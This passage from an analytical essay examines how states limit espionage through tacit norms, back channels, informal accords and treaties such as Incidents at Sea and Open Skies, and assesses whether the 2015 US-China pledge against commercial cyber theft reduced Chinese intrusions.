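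It is still difficult to check compliance and to tell a commercial theft from a military one. The same uncertainty applies to AI models. Learning what a rival's system can do has some of the stabilising value that Kapp describes, but copying the system is closer to taking the blueprints.

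## Rules about spying that exist, unwritten and written

Two lawyers whom Deeks quotes describe a long-standing "gentleman's agreement" among states to ignore espionage in international law. States still follow some rules about it. These range from articles in ratified treaties to habits that no government has acknowledged, some of which have outlasted the treaties.

### Captured spies and expelled diplomats

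Kapp inferred five unstated norms from exposed cases of peacetime spying. Collecting secrets from international waters or airspace is acceptable, but a spy caught on the target's territory faces trial there. The spying state suffers no lasting punishment. The target may keep and take apart any equipment it seizes. If the capture becomes public, the spy can expect to go home after a reasonable interval, through an exchange or a release described as humanitarian, usually after an apology that need not be sincere. If the capture stays secret, the spy may spend decades in prison or be executed.

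A Soviet court sentenced Francis Gary Powers, the U-2 pilot captured in 1960, to three years in prison and seven of hard labour. He served 21 months before Moscow exchanged him in February 1962 for Vilyam Fisher, a KGB colonel whom Americans knew as Rudolf Abel. Fisher had served less than five years of a 30-year sentence. Neither government had promised to make such trades, but Fisher's lawyer, James Donovan, had argued against the death penalty in 1957 partly because the United States might one day want to trade him for an American.

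Governments can exchange captured spies without a treaty because both sides hand over their prisoners at the same moment, so neither has to rely on the other's future conduct. A general agreement on captured spies would also have required governments to say which prisoners were theirs, and Moscow had not acknowledged Fisher. Kapp argues that trust is too low in wartime for case-by-case deals, so states wrote down some protection for captured spies in advance.

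The custom mainly protects foreigners. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, stood trial in Moscow in 1963 with his British courier, Greville Wynne. The Soviet Union executed Penkovsky and traded Wynne the next year for a Soviet spy held in Britain.

Some of Kapp's norms may not be shared rules. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry". China returned the aircraft months later, in pieces. The apology and release fit Kapp's account well. But China would have wanted to examine the plane whatever the United States expected, so keeping captured equipment shows no restraint, unlike keeping a prisoner alive for a trade.

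The written rule on expelling diplomats, in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, lets a host government send any diplomat home without giving a reason, so it need not prove that the person was spying. By unwritten habit, the other government often expels the same number in response. The United States expelled 50 Russian diplomats in March 2001, after the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for spying for Moscow, and Russia expelled 50 Americans. In 2018, after the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, the United States and Russia each expelled 60 of the other's diplomats.

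Expelling the same number of diplomats as the other side lets a government respond without escalating, but it does not always work. In 1986 Washington ordered 25 members of the Soviet mission to the United Nations to leave. Moscow expelled five Americans, and Washington responded by expelling 55 more Soviet diplomats. The exchange stopped after Moscow expelled another five Americans and withdrew the 260 Soviet citizens who worked for American diplomatic posts.

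### A private line between the CIA and the KGB

Rivals who rely on unwritten rules also need a way to discuss suspected breaches. The CIA and the KGB met secretly when one feared the other had wandered "out of bounds", according to The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels*. In 1976 the CIA's director, William Colby, ordered officers to ask the KGB whether it had been involved in the murder of Richard Welch, the agency's station chief in Athens. At the meeting in Vienna, the officers "made it clear we won't stand for it", a source said. Terrorists had killed Welch, and the senior KGB officer resented the question, but the source believed the KGB remembered the warning.

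The *Los Angeles Times* article *An Extraordinary Link for Archenemies in Spying* dates the start of a regular channel between the CIA and the KGB to the early 1980s. The Soviets called it the Gavrilov channel, after an eighteenth-century Russian poet. President Reagan was then calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", so only a handful of senior CIA officials knew of the meetings. A secure telephone later connected KGB headquarters with the CIA, though accounts differ on when. Neither service let an officer attend alone, in case a mole used the meeting to see his handler.

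The nearest thing to a rule behind these contacts was that the services should not kidnap or kill each other's officers. In the late 1970s the KGB planned to have local radicals kidnap a CIA officer in Beirut, but its chief, Yuri Andropov, cancelled the plan at the last minute because he feared a war of attrition with the CIA. So fear of retaliation restrained the KGB even before the regular channel existed. The channel let each side ask whether the other had broken the rule. Soviet officials had persuaded themselves that the CIA was drugging and kidnapping their officers. When the KGB asked about one who had defected, the CIA would reply that he was well, had freedom of movement and was in another country.

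After militants kidnapped the CIA's Beirut station chief, William Buckley, in 1984, the KGB gave little help, and the channel went largely unused until 1989. The two services then used it more often, discussing Iraq, drug trafficking and terrorism. In 1991 the CIA assured the KGB that a senior KGB officer who had died suddenly in Brazil had suffered a heart attack. A former KGB intelligence chief said he believed this and was grateful.

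The CIA and the KGB kept recruiting each other's people. Aldrich Ames was still working for Moscow inside the CIA, and the KGB may have used what it heard at the meetings to check his reports. The Moscow Times cites a source who said that in 1990 the services talked about reducing operations against each other. Around that time Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's Soviet division, told stations abroad that he had little interest in more KGB recruits. But he did so because he thought the KGB was beaten and because each defector cost the agency at least a million dollars. In 1999, American officials were using a similar channel to try to reduce the number of Russian agents in the United States, according to *20 Years of Back Channels Between Intelligence Agencies* (Pincus, 1999), a *Washington Post* report that The Moscow Times also carried.

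### The United States and Israel

Friendly services have more to lose from a quarrel, and some have set limits in an accord. The CIA and Israel's Mossad exchange information but also spy on each other without admitting it. The two countries signed informal accords to clarify the limits and encourage regular cooperation, starting with a secret agreement in 1951. In a footnote, *Why are some international agreements informal?* quotes the journalist Wolf Blitzer on a long-standing understanding that barred the two countries from covert operations against each other.

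In November 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, an analyst in US naval intelligence, outside the Israeli embassy. He had been passing Israel large numbers of classified documents for money, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. Blitzer wrote that American officials had long suspected Israel of "playing fast and loose" with the understanding. In his account, friendly states expect some unobtrusive intelligence collection from each other, but planting a mole in another's intelligence service is far more serious.

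Lipson uses the case to ask what separates a serious violation from "normal cheating". He thinks informal accords of this kind cannot settle the question in advance, but each side can show over time, through complaints and sanctions, how much it will tolerate. By that reasoning, Israel would have learned more about what the United States would tolerate from Pollard's life sentence than from the accord.

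Israel's response suggests that it already knew this limit. Its government apologised, called the operation unauthorised and disbanded the unit that had run Pollard, and it did not acknowledge him as its agent until 1998. An accord can be vague about minor collection and still plainly exclude a paid agent, so the affair only partly supports Lipson. Without the accord's wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was unclear or Israel broke a clear one. Cooperation between the services survived, presumably because both governments valued it more than they resented the breach.

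### Germany's request for a "no-spy" agreement

In 2007 Kapp wrote that no state had ever proposed a formal limit on espionage. Six years later, Germany asked the United States for one. In June 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, was spying in Germany. On 5 August a German delegation went to Washington to seek an agreement between the NSA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence agency.

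DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015) drew on a newspaper's account of government documents. According to the documents, Chancellor Angela Merkel and her foreign minister knew by 7 August that the United States had agreed only to review the idea of a no-spy agreement. Secretary of State John Kerry had appeared willing to discuss it "without making a concrete promise". On 12 August, with a federal election due in September, Merkel's chief of staff nevertheless announced that the Americans had offered a deal, and two days later her spokesman said there would be one. The spokesman later maintained that the government had spoken to the best of its knowledge. Because there was no agreed text, the German government could present American willingness to talk as an offer.

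After it emerged in October that the NSA had targeted Merkel's own mobile phone, Germany pressed harder and demanded a ban on American espionage on its soil, according to a press report reposted by Artepolítica. President Obama promised only that the United States would no longer tap Merkel's phone, the Belfer Center writes. *The Americans Lied to Us* (Leyendecker and Mascolo, 2014) reported that Washington would not promise to stop spying on other German officials. It also refused to let the Germans see the top floor of its embassy in Berlin, which they suspected of housing a surveillance centre. Germany told the Americans that it would regard such a centre as a breach of the Vienna Convention, according to AlterNet's *U.S. May Continue to Spy on German Political Leaders* (2014).

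Expectations for the form of a US-German no-spy agreement fell as the talks went on. In January 2014 the German press expected "political declarations" at most, according to DW's *No-spy agreement fails* (2014). *German official doubtful on binding no-spy deal* (2014) reported that in February Berlin's coordinator for transatlantic relations said he doubted any deal would be legally binding. In May Obama, standing beside Merkel, said that the United States had no "blanket no-spy agreement with any country". Merkel said they still differed over "proportionality", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement* (2014).

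Washington seems to have refused Germany a no-spy agreement mainly because of the precedent. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told her German counterpart that the United States had no such agreement even with its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to reports cited by The Local, American intelligence officials had offered Germany a deal, but the White House rejected it to avoid setting a precedent for other allies. Obama disputed the account.

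Invented numbers can illustrate the worry about precedent. Suppose that by making a promise to Germany, Washington would lose intelligence worth 2 and regain goodwill worth 5, a net gain of 3. If ten other allies then asked for and got the same promise, and each brought only 1 in goodwill for the same loss of 2, Washington would lose 10 on the others. A secret promise would have avoided this, but Merkel's government had already told voters to expect a deal.

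The argument that a state needs to spy to survive hardly applies to US spying on Germany, which was not going to attack the United States. Deeks similarly argues that treating spying as part of self-defence does not justify spying on close allies. Obama's use of the word "blanket" left open the possibility of narrower understandings, and the one with Israel may have been among them.

The dispute continued into July, when Germany expelled the CIA's station chief over allegations that the agency had recruited a German agent. The expulsion caused little stir in Washington, according to the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (2014). Later that month Obama sent senior aides to Berlin, and the two governments agreed on a dialogue that would eventually produce "guiding principles" for their spy agencies (Lewis 2014). The promise about Merkel's phone was the most specific limit Berlin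 was publicly known to have obtained, and Berlin had no way to check whether it was being kept.

### China and Russia

In May 2015 the Chinese and Russian governments signed an agreement on information security that looked closer to what Berlin had wanted. It is published and intended to be legally binding. Each side recognises the other's right to protect its information resources from unlawful use and unauthorised interference, including computer attacks, and promises not to take such actions against the other. Newspapers called it a non-aggression pact for cyberspace, but its wording leaves room to argue over whether secretly copying a file counts as interference.

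Spying between Russia and China appears to have continued. In 2016 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported a sharp rise in Chinese attacks on Russian industries, including defence and aviation. In 2022 Check Point, an Israeli security company, reported that Chinese hackers had targeted Russian defence research institutes. In June 2025 the *New York Times* described an internal planning document in which the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, called China "the enemy" and warned of Chinese efforts to recruit Russian scientists.

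Private companies can mistake who carried out an attack, and the FSB document reached the newspaper through a leak, but the reports come from several independent sources and agree. Moscow and Beijing have little reason to accuse each other publicly, because they value their partnership against Washington. Without public accusations, breaking a binding promise would do little damage to either state's reputation, and the risk of that damage is what would make the promise stronger than an informal one.

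### Surveillance at sea

Rivals have had more success with rules on how to watch each other safely. In the 1960s Soviet and American warships and aircraft regularly harassed one another. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making repeated close passes of an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Washington had proposed talks two months earlier, and Moscow accepted in 1970.

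The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 requires ships on surveillance to keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance", as the Federation of American Scientists summarises it. This assumes that each navy will spy on the other. Ships must not simulate attacks on each other or shine lights at each other's bridges. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two navies review the agreement every year.

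The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement is legally binding, but it did not need a Senate vote. The navies negotiated it in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical subject and to naval staffs who kept the talks away from political attention. Binding agreements can therefore be negotiated quickly when both sides want the same thing.

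The IncSea accord faced a serious test in April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had sent the USS *Harlan County* to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and it accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim that the accord had been breached and had to be renegotiated, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the more extravagant social events.

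Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these reviews, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had in turn changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in defending a navy programme and gave no count of incidents, but his account of both sides adjusting is specific and plausible. The reviews continued for decades, and the two navies held one in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

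The same model is harder to apply to China, and Pedrozo calls an agreement with Beijing "a recipe for disaster". Safety rules depend on each side accepting the other's presence. China objects to American military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, though Washington considers it lawful. In 2014 the United States and China settled for a non-binding memorandum on encounters between their ships and aircraft.

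### Satellites that neither side would name

The day after they signed the naval agreement, Washington and Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, under which each side would check compliance with its own "national technical means of verification". Article XII forbade each side to interfere with the other's means or to impede verification through deliberate concealment (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). "National technical means" referred mainly to spy satellites, so the treaty protected them without either government having to admit that it had any. The United States acknowledged its photographic satellites only in 1978, in a speech by President Carter.

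According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day as the ABM Treaty, contains the same clause. The Agreement also specifies that neither side has to change its existing construction or overhaul practices. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, explain that the ABM Treaty went through the Senate as a treaty, while the Interim Agreement was an executive agreement that President Nixon submitted to both houses of Congress.

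The clause protected only monitoring that was consistent with international law, so it would not have covered a spy plane in the other side's airspace. It was also limited to monitoring the agreement itself. But a satellite that photographs missile silos also photographs whatever else lies beneath its path, so in practice the clause protected much more spying than it described.

Neither country is known to have attacked the other's satellites while the treaty was in force, but they argued about concealment. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* pointed to signs that the Soviet Union was developing ways to hinder American monitoring. The Reagan administration later complained that the Soviets were encrypting the radio signals from missile tests. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic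 Missile Treaty (1972)*. New START repeated the ban on interference in 2010 and expired in February 2026.

### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and in 1957 he offered an exchange of ground observers. Moscow rejected both. Kapp accepts the president's own justification too readily in writing that Eisenhower then had no choice but to order surveillance flights over the Soviet Union. After the Soviets shot down Powers, the State Department blamed them for refusing these offers.

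The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 turned the idea into law, and it took effect in 2002 with more than thirty members in Europe and North America. A member could fly an unarmed aircraft over another's territory at 72 hours' notice, with the host's officials on board. The treaty limited how sharp the cameras could be, and every member could obtain copies of the pictures. A treaty made sense because the flights would have been unlawful without permission and dozens of countries had to agree on quotas and equipment.

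Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 missions. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over its exclave of Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and left in November 2020. Russia said it feared that America's allies would pass pictures from their flights to Washington, and left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other members, but they can no longer fly over Russia, the country most of them wanted to observe.

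The treaty's detailed legal text did not prevent a dispute over compliance. Washington had excellent satellites, so it needed the flights less than its allies did. Satellites are no substitute for the naval agreement, because they do not prevent collisions between warships, which hurt both sides.

### Permission to watch and promises not to

| Rule | Form | What it does about collecting secrets | Record |
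|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of captured spies | Tacit | Nothing | Mostly kept for foreign spies |
| CIA–KGB channel | Private talks | Nothing | Lapsed, then revived |
| US–Israeli accords | Secret and informal | Forbid some of it | Pollard affair |
| Promise about Merkel's phone | Political commitment | Protects one target | Unknown |
| China–Russia agreement | Binding agreement | Appears to forbid some of it | Reported breaches |
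| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Executive agreement | Makes it safer | Mostly kept |
| Satellite clauses | Treaty and executive agreement | Protect it | Disputes over concealment |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | Authorises it within limits | US and Russia left |

In these cases, states wrote binding rules mostly to permit observation or make it safer. Of the binding texts, only the agreement between China and Russia appears to forbid collecting intelligence, and reports suggest that both the limit and the trust behind it are weak. The main exception to the pattern, the 2015 pledge between the United States and China on company secrets, was a political commitment rather than a binding one.

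The inequality used earlier, g ≤ q(V + R), explains much of this. A captain who sails too close to a foreign warship gains little, and the other crew sees him do it. A government that refuses an observation flight is also caught at once. When the gain from cheating (g) is low and the chance of exposure (q) is high, a rule can hold even between enemies. A state that breaks a promise not to collect secrets usually gains a lot and is unlikely to be caught.

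The sample may make agreements to limit spying look rarer than they are. Governments publish permissions and safety rules because pilots and captains have to know them, but they can keep a promise not to spy secret, as the United States and Israel did in 1951. There may be other secret promises that no scandal has exposed. These would weaken the claim that states rarely agree to limit spying, but not that they rarely do so in public.

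The Vienna Convention, which nearly every state has joined, is a better-known exception. It forbids one kind of intelligence collection. A host government may not enter an embassy without permission, and the embassy's archives and official correspondence are inviolable. Governments accepted this limit as part of a larger bargain that protects their own diplomats abroad.

States have followed the treaty rule protecting embassies unevenly. Police rarely force their way into an embassy, but states do hide microphones in them. When the United States built a new embassy in Moscow, the KGB planted listening devices in the structure, and in 1991 the KGB's new chief, Vadim Bakatin, gave the Americans the plans showing where they were. The same treaty covers both kinds of intrusion, so its legal form cannot explain the difference. States probably avoid forced entry more because everyone would see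 it.

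## The US–China pledge of 2015 on commercial cyber theft

In 2014 the United States refused Germany a general no-spy agreement. The next year it made a narrower public pledge with China that neither would steal company secrets over computer networks for commercial gain. The United States maintained that it already did not do this, so in its view only China had to change. The pledge is the best available test of whether an explicit but non-binding rule can stop a state from stealing something it values.

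### Pressure before the summit

The American campaign began in February 2013, when Mandiant, which later became part of the security firm FireEye, published evidence that Unit 61398 of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had been stealing companies' secrets for years. Beijing denied it. President Obama prepared to raise the matter with President Xi Jinping at a summit that June, but Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance drew attention away and weakened his position, as FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts.

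On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. Attorney General Eric Holder called these "the first ever charges against a state actor for this type of hacking" (quoted in Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, 2015). The officers were unlikely to face trial, so the indictment served mainly as an official accusation against named individuals.

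In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for significant theft of trade secrets over computer networks. In late August, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi's state visit in September, Obama told business leaders that the measures would show the United States was more than "mildly upset".

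American officials reacted differently to another theft in the same period, when hackers took data on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps records on US government employees. Many Americans blamed China. The administration treated the theft as ordinary political espionage, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he kind of saluted the hackers, according to Adam Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. Beijing could therefore tell from American conduct which thefts were likely to bring sanctions.

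### What the two presidents promised

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise extended to trade secrets and companies' confidential data, but it applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House published this wording in its fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The same sentence is point 48 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

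The two presidents made the pledge without signing a treaty. Each government issued its own list of results, and each president spoke about the pledge in the White House garden. Obama called it a "common understanding". *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) describes it as a political commitment.

The spoken versions of the pledge differed slightly. Obama's included the words "for commercial advantage". Xi's did not. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi said through his interpreter that neither government would "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties". Taken literally, this also bans stealing a missile design, because it doesn't mention the purpose of the theft. Nobody seems to have read it that way, but the difference shows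 how much the rule depends on the phrase about commercial advantage.

In a less noticed clause among the Chinese list's economic commitments, both countries also affirm that states should not conduct or knowingly support the "misappropriation" of intellectual property to benefit their companies. The clause does not mention computers, so it would cover an employee who carries a firm's secrets out of the building for a foreign government. It is weaker than the cyber pledge because the two governments affirmed a principle for states in general without promising to follow it themselves.

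The pledge came with a procedure for complaints. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and a hotline would handle requests that ran into difficulty. A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for state conduct in cyberspace. The ministers met in December 2015 and June 2016, agreed on guidelines for requests and ran practice exercises. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016 that the hotline was working.

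The agreement did not allow either side to inspect the other. A government that suspected a breach had to find the intrusion itself and then take its evidence to the other government. China's delegation included the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that unnamed American officials believed had taken over much of the hacking from the military after the 2014 indictment.

The pledge did not cover political espionage, which, Burke writes, both leaders tacitly recognised as expected behaviour. The cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin, as summarised in The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?*, thinks the careful wording exempts a wide range of spying. The United States wanted its agencies to stay free to take foreign military and commercial secrets for reasons of national security. The arrangement thus combined an explicit ban on one kind of theft with tacit acceptance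 of the rest. Neither government had to admit to political espionage, because the text does not mention it.

Washington also kept its threat of sanctions. Obama said he could use them "either retrospectively or prospectively" and questioned whether actions would follow the words. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, said in 2018 that the United States "didn't give up anything" to get the promise. This was a good bargain, but it limited how Washington could respond to cheating. A state normally deters a partner from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating too. The United States could not threaten to resume commercial theft that it claimed never to have committed, so its leverage had to come from sanctions, prosecutions and the wider relationship.

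### Purpose, proof and hired hackers

An accuser has to prove several things before an intrusion counts as a breach, and the accused can dispute each of them.

| Words in the pledge | What the accuser must show | What the accused can answer |
|---|---|---|
| "conduct or knowingly support" | Officials ordered the intrusion or knew of it | A contractor or a criminal acted alone |
| "theft" | Somebody took the secrets | The intruders were stopped, or only looked around |
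| "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" | The secrets were meant for a company | The secrets were meant for the armed forces |

Purpose is the hardest of these to prove. Between August 2015 and March 2016, FireEye watched one group collect data on navigational software inside an American technology company and another prepare to remove a European consulting firm's files on technology used in US military projects. FireEye wrote that such data "could equally serve military, security, and economic ends", and that investigators could not classify the theft without seeing how the thief used the data. Evidence of that use would normally be in China.

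Even the American prosecutions did not divide neatly into commercial and military espionage. In August 2014 the Justice Department charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on the C-17 military transport and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. FireEye lists the case as economic espionage, but if the data went to China's air force, the theft would fall outside the pledge.

Many companies make both civilian and military goods. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* noted that the big South Korean and Japanese conglomerates also belong to their countries' defence industries. The two presidents never explained how they distinguished commercial theft from security espionage, and Burke thinks this may have undone the agreement, since Chinese leaders could regard the theft of dual-use technology as a security matter. The Trump administration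 then made that reading easier by treating economic security as part of national security.

Proving that a government knew about a theft is also difficult. FireEye doubted that the 72 groups it tracked all received the same direction from Beijing, because Chinese hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. The word "knowingly" is therefore reasonable, but it also gives officials a reason not to ask a contractor where its files came from.

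Suppose, for illustration, that investigators discover 60 percent of intrusions, can trace half of those to the state, and can show a commercial purpose in a third of the traced cases. They could then prove a breach in 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 10 percent of cases. If the pledge had banned every state intrusion into private companies, they would not have to show a commercial purpose and could prove a breach in 30 percent. That broader ban would have been much easier to enforce, but neither government was likely to accept it, because it would have stopped some of their political espionage.

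### Counting the intrusions

The best-known figures on compliance come from FireEye's report of June 2016. The company counted successful remote entries into victims' networks by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. It found 262 between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 countries or territories, including one inside China.

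FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked roughly 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but only 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that intrusions had fallen 90 percent in two years and that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

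But FireEye found that the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, which the company thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. It concluded that the agreement was one event among several changes already under way rather than a turning point.

The figures also don't measure compliance exactly. The pledge prohibits theft for commercial advantage, but FireEye counted intrusions of every kind, including some against public bodies. The monthly numbers add up to far more than the total of 262 intrusions, so the same intrusion must count in every month it stayed active. Part of the fall could therefore reflect companies finding and removing old intruders, with no change in Chinese policy. FireEye had data only on the networks of its clients and some others, though it considered the data reasonably representative.

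CrowdStrike, a rival security company, reached a different conclusion. It called the pledge "a watershed moment" on the day it was announced. Three weeks later, it reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into five American technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies, starting on 26 September, the day after the pledge. CrowdStrike's software stopped all the attacks, according to *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015). Its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said he had seen "no change in behavior", according to PBS's *Despite cyberagreement, Chinese cyberattacks on U.S. companies continue*.

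CrowdStrike inferred the hackers' purpose from their victims, which seemed more useful for trade secrets than for political intelligence. emptywheel's 2015 blog post *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* objected that blocked attempts do not prove a breach. This is correct on the pledge's wording, since nothing had been stolen, but it does not make the attempts innocent. Three weeks was also a short time for an order from Beijing to reach every unit and contractor. At the end of 2015 the top US counterintelligence official, Bill Evanina, still saw "no indication" from the private sector of any change. These first assessments pointed to continued hacking, but FireEye's larger count six months later suggested there was much less of it.

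In 2018 American officials disagreed about whether China was keeping its pledge. That spring the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded, in a report used to justify tariffs, that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. But Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that in July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence to the 2015 commitments. The trade report's only specific example from after 2015 was the indictment of a Chinese technology company. Painter said this did not clearly show that China had broken its promise. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said most people thought the deal was holding.

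Probably the fairest description of that period came from an unnamed industry source, who told Mitchell the consensus was that observable theft had "decreased but not gone away". The trade office grew more critical in November 2018, when it found that cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR: China hasn't stopped unfair actions*. Its evidence included a security company's report of more attacks on manufacturers, but that report does not by itself show who received any stolen data.

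### Why the intrusions fell

The pledge cannot have caused a decline that began a year earlier. It may have helped keep the number low afterwards, but any such effect is difficult to separate from three other explanations.

The timing of the decline fits well with American pressure as a cause. Mandiant's exposure of Unit 61398 in February 2013 did not quickly reduce the number of intrusions, and more than 70 were active fourteen months later. The number began to fall soon after the indictment of May 2014. John Carlin, the assistant attorney general for national security, agreed with FireEye that attacks had become fewer and more focused. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, he had led the Justice Department's effort against economic espionage, so he had some interest in its success. The sanctions threat came too late to start the decline, but it probably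 explains why Xi made the promise when he did, and perhaps the extra drop before his visit.

Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military. From 2012 he pursued officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which would include soldiers who hacked foreign companies for private clients. He took personal charge of internet policy in February 2014, and at the end of 2015 he moved the military's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. If he already wanted fewer unauthorised operations, he would have lost little by promising the Americans to stop them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar point about compliance with treaties that require little change.

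More careful hackers would also produce lower counts. Segal warned that intrusions could have gone undetected, and quoted Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency official: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." But FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Greater stealth probably accounts for some of the fall, but it would be surprising if dozens of groups had all become nearly undetectable within two years while others kept the same tools.

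Some Chinese hackers seem to have switched from American targets to other countries. The Russian company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), a Kaspersky researcher said that a group called Mirage appeared to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government targets in Russia and its neighbours. FireEye described another group that stopped attacking American victims and then broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. This shift is better explained by American pressure or the pledge than by military reform, because a general crackdown on hacking would not have sent the same groups elsewhere. Separate trends for the United States and other countries would help to settle the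 matter, but FireEye's monthly graph combines them.

The indictment and the reforms therefore probably started the decline, and the sanctions threat produced the pledge. The pledge itself contributed less to the decline. Chinese agencies learned from it what their leader had publicly promised, and American officials could cite it when they complained.

### Copies of the pledge, and what became of them

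Britain reached a similar agreement with China in October 2015, and Mitchell reports that Japan, Australia and other countries did too. In November, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and Russia, stated in their communiqué from Antalya, Turkey, that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (ICT is information and communications technology).

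The G20 text is close to the US–China pledge, but it omits the word "knowingly", so a government could not excuse its support for a theft by pleading ignorance. It also uses "should" where the pledge uses "will". It set up no hotline or complaints procedure.

Each additional signatory was another government with which China could lose credibility. Painter expected Beijing to keep the promise even if relations with Washington worsened, partly because it had accepted similar language elsewhere. By 2021, the United States had accused China of breaking the promise, and Burke was less hopeful. Burke thought Xi may never have meant to keep it for long, or may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that expired when Donald Trump took office. The regular talks had also lapsed by mid-2018, when officials were discussing whether to resume them.

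According to recent American assessments, the restraint is over. In May 2024 the US Trade Representative found that China had "even become more aggressive, particularly through cyber intrusions and cybertheft". In its 2026 report on threats to technology companies, CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the sector to groups linked to China, and thought they were motivated partly by an interest in intellectual property. One password-guessing campaign affected more than 340 American organisations. Some accusations made in 2026 concern AI models.

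Both sources may be biased, since the trade office was reviewing its own tariffs and CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers. The 58 percent figure is a share, so it does not show whether the number of Chinese intrusions has risen since 2016, and neither source shows that stolen files reached Chinese companies. Still, two very different observers agree that large-scale theft continues, and it is hard to find a recent assessment that credits the pledge with restraining it.

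### Whether a treaty or silence would have done better

A treaty would have had the advantage of binding both Xi and Obama's successor, so neither could have treated it as a personal understanding. Breaking it would also have done more damage to the violator's reputation.

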